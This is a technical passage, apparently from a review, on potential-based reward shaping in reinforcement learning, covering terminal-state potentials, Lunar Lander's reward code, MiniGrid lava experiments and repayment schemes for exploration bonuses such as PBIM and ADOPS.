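The reward for an ordinary step is L(s′) − L(s) minus a fuel cost, which is at most 0.3 for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. The code then sets the reward to −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen, and to +100 if the craft comes to rest. These values replace L(s′) − L(s) and the fuel cost on the last step instead of being added to them.

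An earlier version of the Gymnasium documentation described the ±100 as an additional reward. The current page, *Lunar Lander*, corrects this and describes the last reward as "replaced (not added to)" by the ±100. The same assignments appear in the code of plangym, a third-party library that builds a faster version of the environment on Gymnasium's.

Adding up the rewards of an episode that ends in a landing or a crash gives

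L(s_{N−1}) − L(s₀) − fuel ± 100,

where "fuel" covers every step but the last. Apart from the fuel and the ±100, the agent's score depends on how good its situation was one step before the end. This is the remainder from the 2010 fix, with γ = 1. For a craft that comes to rest, the last two states are practically the same, so overwriting the last step's progress hardly matters. In a crash, it removes whatever the impact itself does to the craft's speed and tilt.

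Given the constants in the file, the craft starts about 1.41 distance units above the pad, so L(s₀) is about −141, minus a penalty for its random initial speed. A craft standing on the pad on both legs has L = 20, so landing there earns at least 161 points for progress and 100 for coming to rest, before fuel is deducted. Landing at the same height but halfway to the edge of the screen earns 50 points less. The whole difference is in the progress score, because according to Gymnasium the craft receives the +100 on or off the pad.

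Applying the zero rule to L would change the task. The last reward for a landing would be 100 − L(s_{N−1}). The total reward for the episode would then be 100 − L(s₀) − fuel wherever the craft landed, so the agent would have no reason to aim for the pad.

So the overwritten last step is a fault only if progress was meant as a hint rather than as part of the task. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, which reports each part of the reward separately, lists the progress term as "Shaping reward", which suggests it was meant as a hint. But the benchmark counts an episode as solved at 200 points, which no agent can reach without points for progress. In the benchmark, then, approaching the pad is part of the task. Anyone who adds potential-based shaping to Lunar Lander should treat the whole existing reward as R and apply the zero rule only to the added potential.

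The progress term also lacks the factor γ. An agent that discounts future rewards therefore gets an extra (1 − γ)L(s) for each state it passes through, in addition to the remainder at the end. With γ = 0.99 and L = −100, this lowers its reward by about 1 point per step, which gives it a mild incentive to hurry.

Grześ proved in the 2010 thesis that shaping rewards without γ can change the best policy, but defended them for large tasks in which learning a good policy quickly matters more than eventually learning the best one. In tests on a chain of 128 states with a penalty for each step, the form without γ converged with both positive and negative potentials, while ordinary shaping did not. In a maze with a dead end, the potential led the agent into a corner, where it got stuck.

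### How papers of 2026 state the rule

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* builds the zero into the definition of the potential. The method trains a network r(s) on a vision language model's choices between pairs of images, according to which is closer to the goal. The potential is

- Φ(s) = 0 if s is a terminal state,
- Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)) otherwise,

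where the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A sigmoid never returns exactly 0, so without the separate case every end state would have a positive potential.

Unlike the definition, the pseudocode in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* sets the next potential to the network's raw output without checking for a terminal state. It also stores each step without a termination flag, but the method needs to identify which steps ended an episode to correctly recompute stored steps' shaping rewards whenever the network has improved. An implementation that follows the pseudocode literally would lose the policy invariance that the paper relies on.

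Bahrpeyma treats the condition on the end-state term as a later qualification, not part of the 1999 theorem, and extends it to potentials that change during training. If Φ_k is the potential at step k, the shaping reward has to be γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s), so that the terms for entering and leaving a state use the same version of the potential and still cancel. The condition at the end of an episode stays the same.

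The condition is still easy to miss. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to chip design, includes a proof of policy invariance for any potential. The proof correctly sums the shaping rewards and shows that two episodes with the same start and end receive the same total. It then concludes that the optimal policy is unchanged. This does not follow in the paper's placement task, where the agent starts from an empty layout and its actions determine the final one, so different policies can receive different totals.

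But the agent's task is to choose between different final layouts, and the proof doesn't cover comparisons between them. The shaping total depends only on the final layout, as stated in the proof, and this dependence can change the best policy. The conclusion would follow if the potential were 0 for every finished layout, or if all finished layouts had the same potential and every episode had the same length.

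### A test for code

Since the zero rule makes the discounted shaping sum equal to −Φ(s₀) in every episode that terminates, a programmer can check an implementation by logging that sum. Before the loop, the code stores `phi_start = phi_s` and sets `total = 0` and `discount = 1`. After computing each F, it runs

```
total += discount * F
discount *= gamma
```

and when an episode terminates, `total + phi_start` should be 0, apart from rounding errors.

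If it is not 0, the size of the gap helps locate the mistake. Suppose an agent walks from cell 3 of the corridor through cell 4 to the goal, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two cells, and the designer's function returns 0.8 for the goal. The sum should be −0.4.

| Implementation | First F | Last F | Discounted sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | 0.14 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
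| No check for the end | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.248 | γ²Φ(goal) = 0.648 |
| Last shaping reward dropped | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | γΦ(cell 4) = 0.54 |
| γ missing from F | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.34 | (1 − γ)Φ(cell 4) = 0.06 |

The log has to use the same γ as the shaping reward. Summing the shaping rewards without discounting would give −0.46 for the correct code and raise a false alarm. If the program rescales or clips rewards before the agent receives them, a log of F alone will miss any errors this introduces, so it helps to compare the rewards that reach the agent with and without shaping.

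*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example of a healthy log in its navigation task. The starting state has a potential of −1, so the discounted sum is 1 for every episode that ends at the goal or in lava. Episodes that run out of time still have a small end-state term, so they should be logged separately from episodes that terminate.

The designer's own potential may be a poor choice for the test. If it is minus the distance to the goal, it is already 0 at the goal, so code that never checks for termination will pass on every episode that ends there. Giving each state a fixed random potential during the test makes such accidental passes very unlikely. The test should also include at least one episode for each way the task can end.

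## What the last step pays under the zero rule, and how this affects learning

The zero rule protects the best policy with a single correction on the last step, −Φ(s_{N−1}), which is the whole potential of the state the agent leaves, with the sign reversed. The timing makes no difference to an agent that already knows what all its actions are worth. An agent that is still learning meets a large reward or penalty for ending the episode, often before it has any idea what it would have earned by going on. (The correction also wipes out any lasting reward for having ended near the goal, which some designers want to keep.)

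### Endings that pay and endings that cost

If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, every ending adds a bonus equal to the distance that remained before the last step. This includes crashes, so the agent gets a larger bonus for crashing far from the goal than for crashing next to it. If the potentials are positive, every ending reduces the agent's reward, even when it reaches the goal. In the corridor with potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the agent gets only 0.4 for entering a goal worth 1.

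The sign of Φ(s) also determines whether shaping rewards or penalizes the agent for staying in s, since the shaping reward for that step is γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s).

| | Φ below 0 | Φ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | small bonus, (1 − γ) × size of Φ | small charge, (1 − γ)Φ |
| Ending the episode | large bonus, the size of Φ | large charge, Φ |

Wiewiora's equivalence result implies that, in a state with Φ = −0.5, a shaped agent whose Q-values start at 0 learns like an unshaped agent whose Q-values in that state start at −0.5. A crash worth 0 then looks better than any action the agent has not yet tried there. With Φ = 0.5, untried actions start at 0.5, so the crash looks worse than all of them. Wiewiora also warns that low starting values can make the time needed to find a goal exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas high ones keep it polynomial if the environment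 is deterministic.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, noticed early on that shaping can reward an agent for a bad ending. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages an agent moves through in a task. In their example, the agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, for a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode without that reward. They compute a value for each stage from the diagram alone, which gives 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards (with γ = 0.9), and use minus this value as the potential. Breaking a decoration then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1, while an ordinary step gives 0.09 or 0.1. They regretted this but saw no way to avoid it, because good and bad endings must have the same potential.

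Reversing the sign of the potential would have changed the result. With Φ equal to the stage's value, breaking a decoration gives −0.9 or −1, and delivering the coffee gives 1 − 1 = 0.

The bonus did no visible harm in their grid worlds, where shaping improved ordinary Q-learning, probably because they started all Q-values at 2. The first time the agent breaks a decoration, its estimate for that action moves from 2 towards 0.9 or 1. After an ordinary step, the estimate moves only towards about 1.9, so the agent still values breaking a decoration less than an ordinary step. In a continuous task with neural networks, shaping made all their methods worse when one network had to learn ten tasks, though they do not attribute this to the endings.

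Müller and Kudenko turn the same reasoning into a design rule. When the agent first tries an action, the action gains favour if the learning target is above the starting estimate and loses favour if it is below. The target for a step that ends the task is just r − Φ(s), because nothing follows. If the estimates start at 0, entering the goal should give more than 0 and any other ending less than 0, so every potential has to satisfy

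r_other < Φ(s) < r_goal,

where r_goal is the reward for entering the goal and r_other the reward for every other step. With a goal reward of 1 and nothing elsewhere, potentials should lie between 0 and 1. (For other starting values Q₀, they subtract (1 − γ)Q₀ from both limits. A learner that counts the value of a terminal state as 0 needs to subtract the whole of Q₀.)

If every step, including the one into the goal, has a reward of −1, the two limits are equal and no potential satisfies the rule. The difference between a good ending and a bad one has to come from the task's own reward.

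*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* follows this rule, which explains the factor of 0.9 in its potential. The goal reward is 1, so the agent always receives at least 0.1 on reaching the goal. The experiments cannot show whether this helps, because no episode ends at a goal. The robot-arm episodes stop only after 500 or 280 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the object is in place.

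### Early deaths in lava

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measures what happens when shaping rewards bad endings. It uses two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner through a single gap in a line that crosses the grid. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal after n steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/324, and time runs out at step 324. The map changes with every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

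The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy network and a critic network that estimates values. The study comprises 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition, all with the same PPO settings. Its two main potentials are minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so they are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, and the other uses the length of the shortest open path.

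Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5. The starting distance is √72, or about 8.5 cells, and a step forward shortens the remaining distance by at most 1 cell, so the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that considers only the next reward would choose the lava.

In the table, "early deaths" is the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava. "Success" is the area under the success curve, roughly the average success rate over all of training.

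| Potential | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Success, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 | Success, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.56 | 0.187 | 0.44 |
| Shortest path | 0.289 | 0.84 | 0.430 | 0.79 |
| Straight line | 0.533 | 0.45 | 0.582 | 0.45 |

With both views, agents with a potential died more often early on. The shortest-path agents still learned the lava task faster than the unshaped ones (p = 0.0499 with the larger view and 0.007 with the smaller) and the straight-line ones (p = 0.014 and 0.010). The researchers preregistered these comparisons of learning speed. The death rates are exploratory results, although the researchers derived the expected increase from the formula.

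Early deaths did so little damage because the unshaped agents' main problem was finding the gap in the lava. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their episodes ended in lava, but they soon learned to avoid it. After about 100,000 steps they mostly failed by running out of time, and 88% of those episodes ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads agents straight through the gap. With the larger view, only 6% of episodes under this potential ran out of time before the agent crossed, compared with 23% under the straight-line potential. Extra deaths in a simulator only require some resets, but for a robot that learns in the real world, they might matter more than the time saved.

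It is hard to say how many of the extra deaths come from the last-step bonus. Halfway along the path, the shortest-path potential gives the same 0.5 bonus for dying, yet it caused far fewer deaths than the straight-line potential with the larger view. The straight-line potential also steers the agent towards the lava wherever the gap is, which probably explains much of the difference. No condition in the experiment kept this steering but removed the bonus.

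One condition lowered the straight-line potential by about 0.118 in cells next to lava, as a deterrent. But the zero rule returns whatever the potential takes away, so the bonus for stepping into the lava from one of those cells grew by 0.118. The gap, which is the only way through, also became less attractive because it lies next to lava. The early death rate was 0.563, against 0.533 without the deterrent, and learning was no faster.

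A low death rate doesn't prove that agents are learning well, either. As a control, the researchers rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal without penalizing them for moving away. Only 7.7% of these agents' early episodes on the lava task ended in lava. But the agents failed to learn to reach the goal in all 20 runs, ten on each task, because they went round in loops collecting the bonus.

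### Why lava is never the best choice

Suppose the agent is six cells from the goal on a shortest path of 12 cells, so that Φ = −0.5. Stepping into lava gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.5. Walking to the goal gives shaping rewards between 0.083 and 0.088 on each of the six steps, and with γ = 0.99 their discounted sum is also exactly 0.5. The agent then receives the goal's own reward as well.

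Standing still gives the agent 0.005 per step, which would also add up to 0.5 if it went on for ever. So dying has no advantage in the long run even over doing nothing. But PPO does not look at the long run directly. It judges an action by the surprises that follow, where the surprise on a step is

δ = r + F + γV(s′) − V(s),

with V the critic's estimate. Each later surprise counts less by a factor of γλ, where λ is a setting of the algorithm, here 0.95. The factor is therefore 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. If the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, standing still gets a credit of 0.005/(1 − 0.94), or about 0.08, and stepping into the lava gets 0.5. Dying looks about six times as good.

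The 0.5 bonus for stepping into the lava misleads the agent only until the critic learns to predict it. The value of a state under shaping is V(s) − Φ(s), so a trained critic predicts an extra 0.5 in this cell. For the step into the lava, δ is then 0 + 0.5 − (V(s) + 0.5) = −V(s), the same as without shaping.

Two things could slow this down in the MiniGrid runs. The potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, but the critic has to estimate it from a small patch. The code also rescales rewards during training, so the cancellation is only approximate.

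### Adding a constant to the potential

Since the sign of Φ matters so much, a designer may want to move the whole potential up or down. Adding a constant c in every non-terminal state, and keeping 0 in terminal ones, has two effects:

- on an ordinary step, γ(Φ(s′) + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = F − (1 − γ)c
- on a step that ends the task, 0 − (Φ(s) + c) = F − c

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the discounted return of every episode that terminates by exactly c, so the best policy stays the same. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the reward falls by 0.01 on each ordinary step and by 1 on the last.

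Müller and Kudenko choose the change they want on ordinary steps, b, and set c = −b/(1 − γ). They aim to cancel a constant task reward and the influence of the starting Q-values, Q₀, so that the potential alone determines which actions look good at first. For ordinary steps with a task reward of r, they use b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. This has the same effect on ordinary steps as the constant reward shift that Sun and colleagues studied, but here the last step compensates for it. Even a modest b can therefore make the last-step reward very large. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, ending the episode adds an extra 100 to the reward.

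A bad start can spoil even a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent Φ = V\* on a 25 × 25 grid. It learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. They then tested shifted potentials on three tasks:

| Task | Task reward | Values of b that worked | Change to the last reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (γ = 0.95) | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | 0.05Q₀ | Q₀ |
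| Grid (γ = 0.95) | −1 per step | 1 + 0.05Q₀, in some runs | 20 + Q₀ |
| Cart Pole (γ = 0.99) | +1 per step | 0 and below | 0 or a charge |
| Mountain Car (γ = 0.99) | −1 per step | 0 and 1, with 1 the best | 0 or +100 |

The grid experiments used starting values of −1, 0 and 1, with five runs for each setting. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent converged within 250,000 steps at only one of the tested values of b, the one the formula gives.

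With a reward of −1 per step, the right b worked very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. Episodes stopped after 250 steps, and Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 there, so the agent received about 20 extra for entering whichever cell it reached on the last step. Some agents then kept going back to that cell instead of looking for the goal. Their input did not include the time, so they could not tell that they had received the extra reward only because it was step 250.

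In Cart Pole, any ending before the time limit is a failure. Ignoring the original potential, b = 1 gives a reward of 2 for each step of balancing and 101 for dropping the pole. Balancing forever would still give a higher discounted return, 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. But an untrained agent drops the pole quickly, so it keeps receiving 101 and never gets near 200. This fits the result for positive b, where the agents' scores stayed close to zero.

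Müller and Kudenko reverse the signs in the published conference abstract, writing that b ≥ 0 helps and b < 0 fails. This is almost certainly a slip, because by their formula b should be about −1 for this task.

In Mountain Car, the agent must build up speed to drive out of a valley, and only success ends the task, so a bonus of 100 for ending is now an advantage. A negative b would penalize the agent at least as heavily for reaching the top, unless b is very small. The agents in these two tasks used neural networks, with ten runs per setting, and did not get stuck on the time limit as the agents on the grid had.

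So lowering the potential helps when the aim is to end the episode and hurts when ending means failure. The lava task has both kinds of ending, and the shift changes the last step's shaping reward in the same direction for both. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that their method is less suitable when the difference between terminal states matters.

### A shift that did not stop the loops

The 2026 MiniGrid study also tried a shift to address a different problem. On SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. In those 3 runs, the agent went in loops until time ran out in almost every episode. No unshaped run failed like this, and all 10 shortest-path runs with the larger view learned.

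The reward for standing still was an obvious possible cause of the failed runs. An agent that stays as far from the goal as it started gets 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode without discounting. In the failed runs, the agent collected a total of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal. Discounting removes this advantage, but the researchers suspected that the reward for standing still might still affect training.

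They therefore raised the potential by 1, so that it went from 0 at the start to almost 1 beside the goal. Standing still anywhere closer to the goal than the start now earned a negative shaping reward. This did not stop the looping. Two of 10 runs never learned, compared with 3 of 10 before, and with so few runs that difference means nothing. Average success over training was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the unshifted potential and 0.94 without shaping. They conclude that the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. They chose this test after seeing the first results, so it is exploratory.

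The shift also introduced a problem that makes the result harder to interpret. The shortest path in this grid has 12 moves, so the cell beside the goal had a potential of 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92, and entering the goal reduced the agent's reward by this amount. An agent that arrives after 20 steps receives 0.94 from the task and is left with about 0.03. After 30 steps, the reduction is larger than the task reward. An untrained agent usually takes much longer, so its first successes would have ended with a penalty.

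This breaks Müller and Kudenko's rule that potentials should stay below the goal reward, which in this task falls to 0.1 by the time limit. It may be why 5 of the 10 shifted runs still had a training success rate below 0.05 after 500,000 steps, compared with 3 of the unshifted runs. The two shifted runs that never learned may have failed for a different reason from the three unshifted runs. A fairer test would reduce the potential's range as well as shift it, so that standing still gives a negative reward and reaching the goal always gives a positive one.

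The researchers suggest two other causes for the loops but tested neither. With a small view, the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ, or rescaling the rewards may give the shaping too much weight. They also did not try the shift on the lava task, where it would have turned the 0.5 reward for dying halfway along the path into a 0.5 penalty. It is unknown whether this would have reduced the early deaths.

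## Exploration bonuses that are paid back at the end of the episode

A designer needs some idea of which states are promising in order to write down a potential. Designers who lack this often reward the agent for finding something new instead. *Intrinsic motivation* is a bonus for novelty or surprise that the program computes from the agent's own experience and adds to the task's reward. The simplest kind gives a bonus of α/n on the agent's n-th visit to a state. Other kinds reward surprise, measured by how badly a network predicts the agent's next observation. Random network distillation (RND), the method of *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is the bonus, and it shrinks as observations become familiar.

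Such bonuses can change the best policy. An agent rewarded for surprise can collect reward forever by staying in front of a screen that shows random images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a "noisy TV" in a maze and found that it slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with long enough training. New bonuses are still tested on this problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, uses a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells show random observations. RND has a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so sparse that a random agent leaves the first room only once every few million steps. After collecting the rewards they had learned to get, RND agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull.

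Bonuses based on visit counts can also make it worthwhile for the agent to wait. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Suppose α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 and the agent is beside the goal. Waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal by 1 − γ = 0.005, but the second, third and fourth counts in the same cell give bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent therefore does best to wait three steps before entering the goal.

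### From a stream of bonuses to a potential

Let F_t be the bonus on step t, for t from 0 to N − 1, and let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then U_t = F_t + γU_{t+1}, which rearranges to

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}.

With the potential Φ_t = −U_t, the bonus F_t equals γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, so any sequence of bonuses is already a potential difference. Computing the reward doesn't require knowing U_t in advance, because the reward contains only the difference F_t.

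Ordinary bonuses are still not safe, although this potential satisfies the zero rule: no bonuses remain after the last step, so U_N = 0. They are unsafe because the total is −Φ₀ = U₀, and U₀ depends on everything the agent goes on to do, whereas an ordinary potential's Φ₀ depends only on the starting state.

Forbes and colleagues therefore choose the end potential that makes the whole sum γ^N Φ_N − Φ₀ equal to zero, which is Φ_N = −U₀/γ^N. This changes only the reward on the last step:

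- F′_t = F_t, for t < N − 1
- F′_{N−1} = −Σ F_n/γ^{N−1−n}, for n from 0 to N − 2

In potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives exploration bonuses as usual until the last step, when it gets no new bonus and all the earlier ones are subtracted from its reward. A bonus received k steps before the end is first multiplied by 1/γ^k, so that the subtraction exactly cancels it after discounting.

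The total from the start is now zero in every episode. From a later step t onwards, the remaining sum is

−Σ F_n/γ^{t−n}, for n from 0 to t − 1,

which is the debt the agent has already run up. Its next actions cannot change this amount, because any new bonus adds an equal debt, so the best policy stays the same.

This argument needs two assumptions. First, a bonus must not depend on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts, prediction errors and RND meet this condition, but empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's future actions have a large influence, does not. Second, every episode must end, because the bonuses are cancelled only at the end. Bahrpeyma also assumes a fixed horizon, but the proof doesn't need one. Episodes may differ in length because N does not appear in the remaining sum.

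### Spreading the repayment

If bonuses are always positive, the last reward can be very negative. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, when one of those states may be the goal. Their normalised version subtracts a running average F̄ of past bonuses from each bonus, and repays what is left:

- F′_t = F_t − F̄, for t < N − 1
- F′_{N−1} = −Σ F′_n/γ^{N−1−n}, for n from 0 to N − 2

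Take an episode of five steps with bonuses 1, 1, 0, 2 and 0, no discounting, and a running average of 0.8.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| PBIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Normalised PBIM | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Repayment after one step | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Plain PBIM takes back all 4 on the last step. The normalised version takes back 0.8 on each of the first four steps, 3.2 in total, and the remaining 0.8 on the last. If the running average were 1.5, it would take back 6 over the first four steps and give back 2 on the last, so an episode with fewer bonuses than usual ends with a positive reward. With γ = 0.99, discounting would raise the amount plain PBIM takes back from 4 to 4.09.

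The last row shows a variant from the extended paper, where Forbes and colleagues generalise the method and call it generalized reward matching. In this variant, the agent repays each bonus D steps after receiving it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The assumptions and guarantee are the same as for PBIM.

### Keys and cliffs

The DoorKey experiments trained PPO agents with a memory layer for 10 million steps, in episodes of at most 640 steps. The table gives the average episode length in steps after training and, in brackets, the millions of training steps needed to reach that average. "Failed" means agents were still running out of time.

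| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | failed | failed |
| Never repaid | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29) | failed | failed |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |

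In the first setting, waiting beside the goal is never worthwhile, and all the methods finish within two steps of each other. In the last, normalised PBIM learned almost five times as fast as the bonus without repayment and found a shorter route. But that route took 51 steps, which is far from the best possible, since agents that repaid after 10 steps needed only about 38. PBIM guarantees that the best policy stays the same, and these agents had not found it. Forbes and colleagues suggest that repaying at the very end can make it too hard for agents to learn that the bonuses are worth nothing overall. The delay was deliberate, because an agent that learns this early loses the bonuses' help with exploration.

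Each figure seems to come from a single training run. The significance tests compare episodes within those runs, so they cannot show how much results vary between runs.

The second task was cliff walking, in which the agent moves along the edge of a cliff to a goal. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary step and −100 for falling. The agent used Q-learning, with ten runs per method and an RND bonus set so that it would not fade. The task is easy without a bonus, so it tests only whether the bonus does harm. In the first paper, agents with plain RND or plain PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those with no bonus.

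The extended paper repeated this experiment with a faster decline in random moves and 5,000 training episodes instead of 4,000. Plain RND also succeeded this time, but it took about 4,000 episodes, compared with about 500 without a bonus. Its failure in the first paper was therefore at least partly due to slow learning.

A longer cliff, 50 cells wide, was meant to show that PBIM helps when rewards are hard to find. In the first paper, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than agents without a bonus, though no method learned a stable route. In the rerun, agents without a bonus earned more during training than those with normalised PBIM, and by the end both were close to the best possible score. The two papers list the same settings for this task, so the cause of the difference is unclear, and PBIM's advantage here is doubtful.

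### Information that outlasts the episode

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to the repayment itself. What an agent discovers in one episode is still useful in the next, so they consider it inappropriate to cancel a bonus for information when the episode ends. (The agent keeps its knowledge either way. Their complaint is about what the reward signals.)

Another approach uses a potential that depends on the whole training history, never falls and has an upper limit. An example is the number of different levers, out of 100, that an agent has tried. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on an agent can gain hardly anything by raising it within an episode. There is a proof that, for any margin ε, the best policy under shaping is within ε of optimal after some point in training. This is weaker than PBIM's guarantee, which is exact and holds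 from the start.

The experiments used PPO in Mountain Car, with ten runs per method. Rewarding the agent for its current distance from the valley floor taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but didn't help. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

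In their proof sketch, they compare only the potentials at the last step. If episodes differ in length, a potential that has settled at a positive constant still gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. In Mountain Car only success ends an episode early, so this effect would have helped the agent.

### When the repayment explodes

A more practical problem is the size of the final subtraction, which grows by a factor of 1/γ for each step since the bonus was given. In a DoorKey episode that runs for all 640 steps, the amount subtracted for a first-step bonus is about 25 times the bonus with γ = 0.995, and about 600 times with γ = 0.99. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99. Over 4,500 steps, the factor is 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰,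 or more than 10¹⁹.

They did observe rewards of this size. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. Normalising did not help. They ran each version only once, but the arithmetic is enough to explain the failure. Subtracting the bonuses sooner keeps the extra amount subtracted small, and a delay of one step worked best in their tests. Even so, agents with this delay scored significantly lower than agents with ordinary RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without (p = 0.031).

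### Correcting only the bonuses that change a decision

Every repayment scheme makes the total bonus independent of the agent's actions, which is more than is needed to preserve the best policy. For example, a bonus that copied the task's reward would not change the best policy, yet PBIM would cancel it. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) lets the total depend on the agent's actions and adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise change which actions look good.

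The method needs separate value estimates for the task's rewards (E) and the bonuses (I). For an action that leads from s to s′ with bonus F, it computes

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F.

This is the amount that would have to be added to the bonus to make the action exactly as good as the current policy when both kinds of reward count. The correction is then

- min(0, Ω − ε), if the action is worse than the current policy on the task's rewards alone
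- max(0, Ω), otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task rewards and 3 in bonuses. An action worth 9 in task rewards has a bonus of 2.5 and leads to later bonuses worth 2.5, for a total of 14. It is worse at the task but looks better overall, so ADOPS lowers its bonus by just over 1, which brings the total just below 13. With a bonus of 1, the total would have been 12.5, and ADOPS would have left it alone.

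Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies for any bonus, even one that depends on later actions. Episodes need not end, because nothing is put off until a last step. But the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies, meaning that changing the action in any single state would not be clearly better. So unlike PBIM's guarantee, which depends only on the rewards, this one also depends on how well the agent learns.

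They also tested a version called ADOPES, which starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases the correction in, because value estimates are poor early in training. Another comparison method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Each method except the repayment methods had 20 runs in Montezuma's Revenge.

PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. ADOPS and ADOPES both finished with much higher scores than PIES (p < 0.0001). Both also had higher average scores than ordinary RND, but the paper reports a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since ADOPES was the best of three versions tested in a single game.

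## Fixed horizons that belong to the task

In a task with a fixed horizon, such as a football match or a trading day, the best action can depend on how much time is left. The agent can also be in almost any state when time runs out, so a potential designed for ordinary states becomes the terminal potential.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the effect of time with the Last Moment problem, a task with two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there has a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step, when no time is left for the penalty.

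The standard way to find such a plan is backward induction, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses for finite horizons. One first works out the best action with one step left, then uses the result to find the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the start. For T = 4 and γ = 1, the values of the two actions in A are:

| Steps left | Stay | Jump | Best action |
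|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Jump |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Stay |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Stay |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | Stay |

The rewards and the effects of the actions are the same on every step, yet the best action changes at the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), which applies the same method to a physics problem, divides such policies into a stationary phase, in which time does not matter, and a non-stationary phase near the end, when few rewards remain. In the Last Moment problem, the second phase lasts one step.

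### Any state can be the last one

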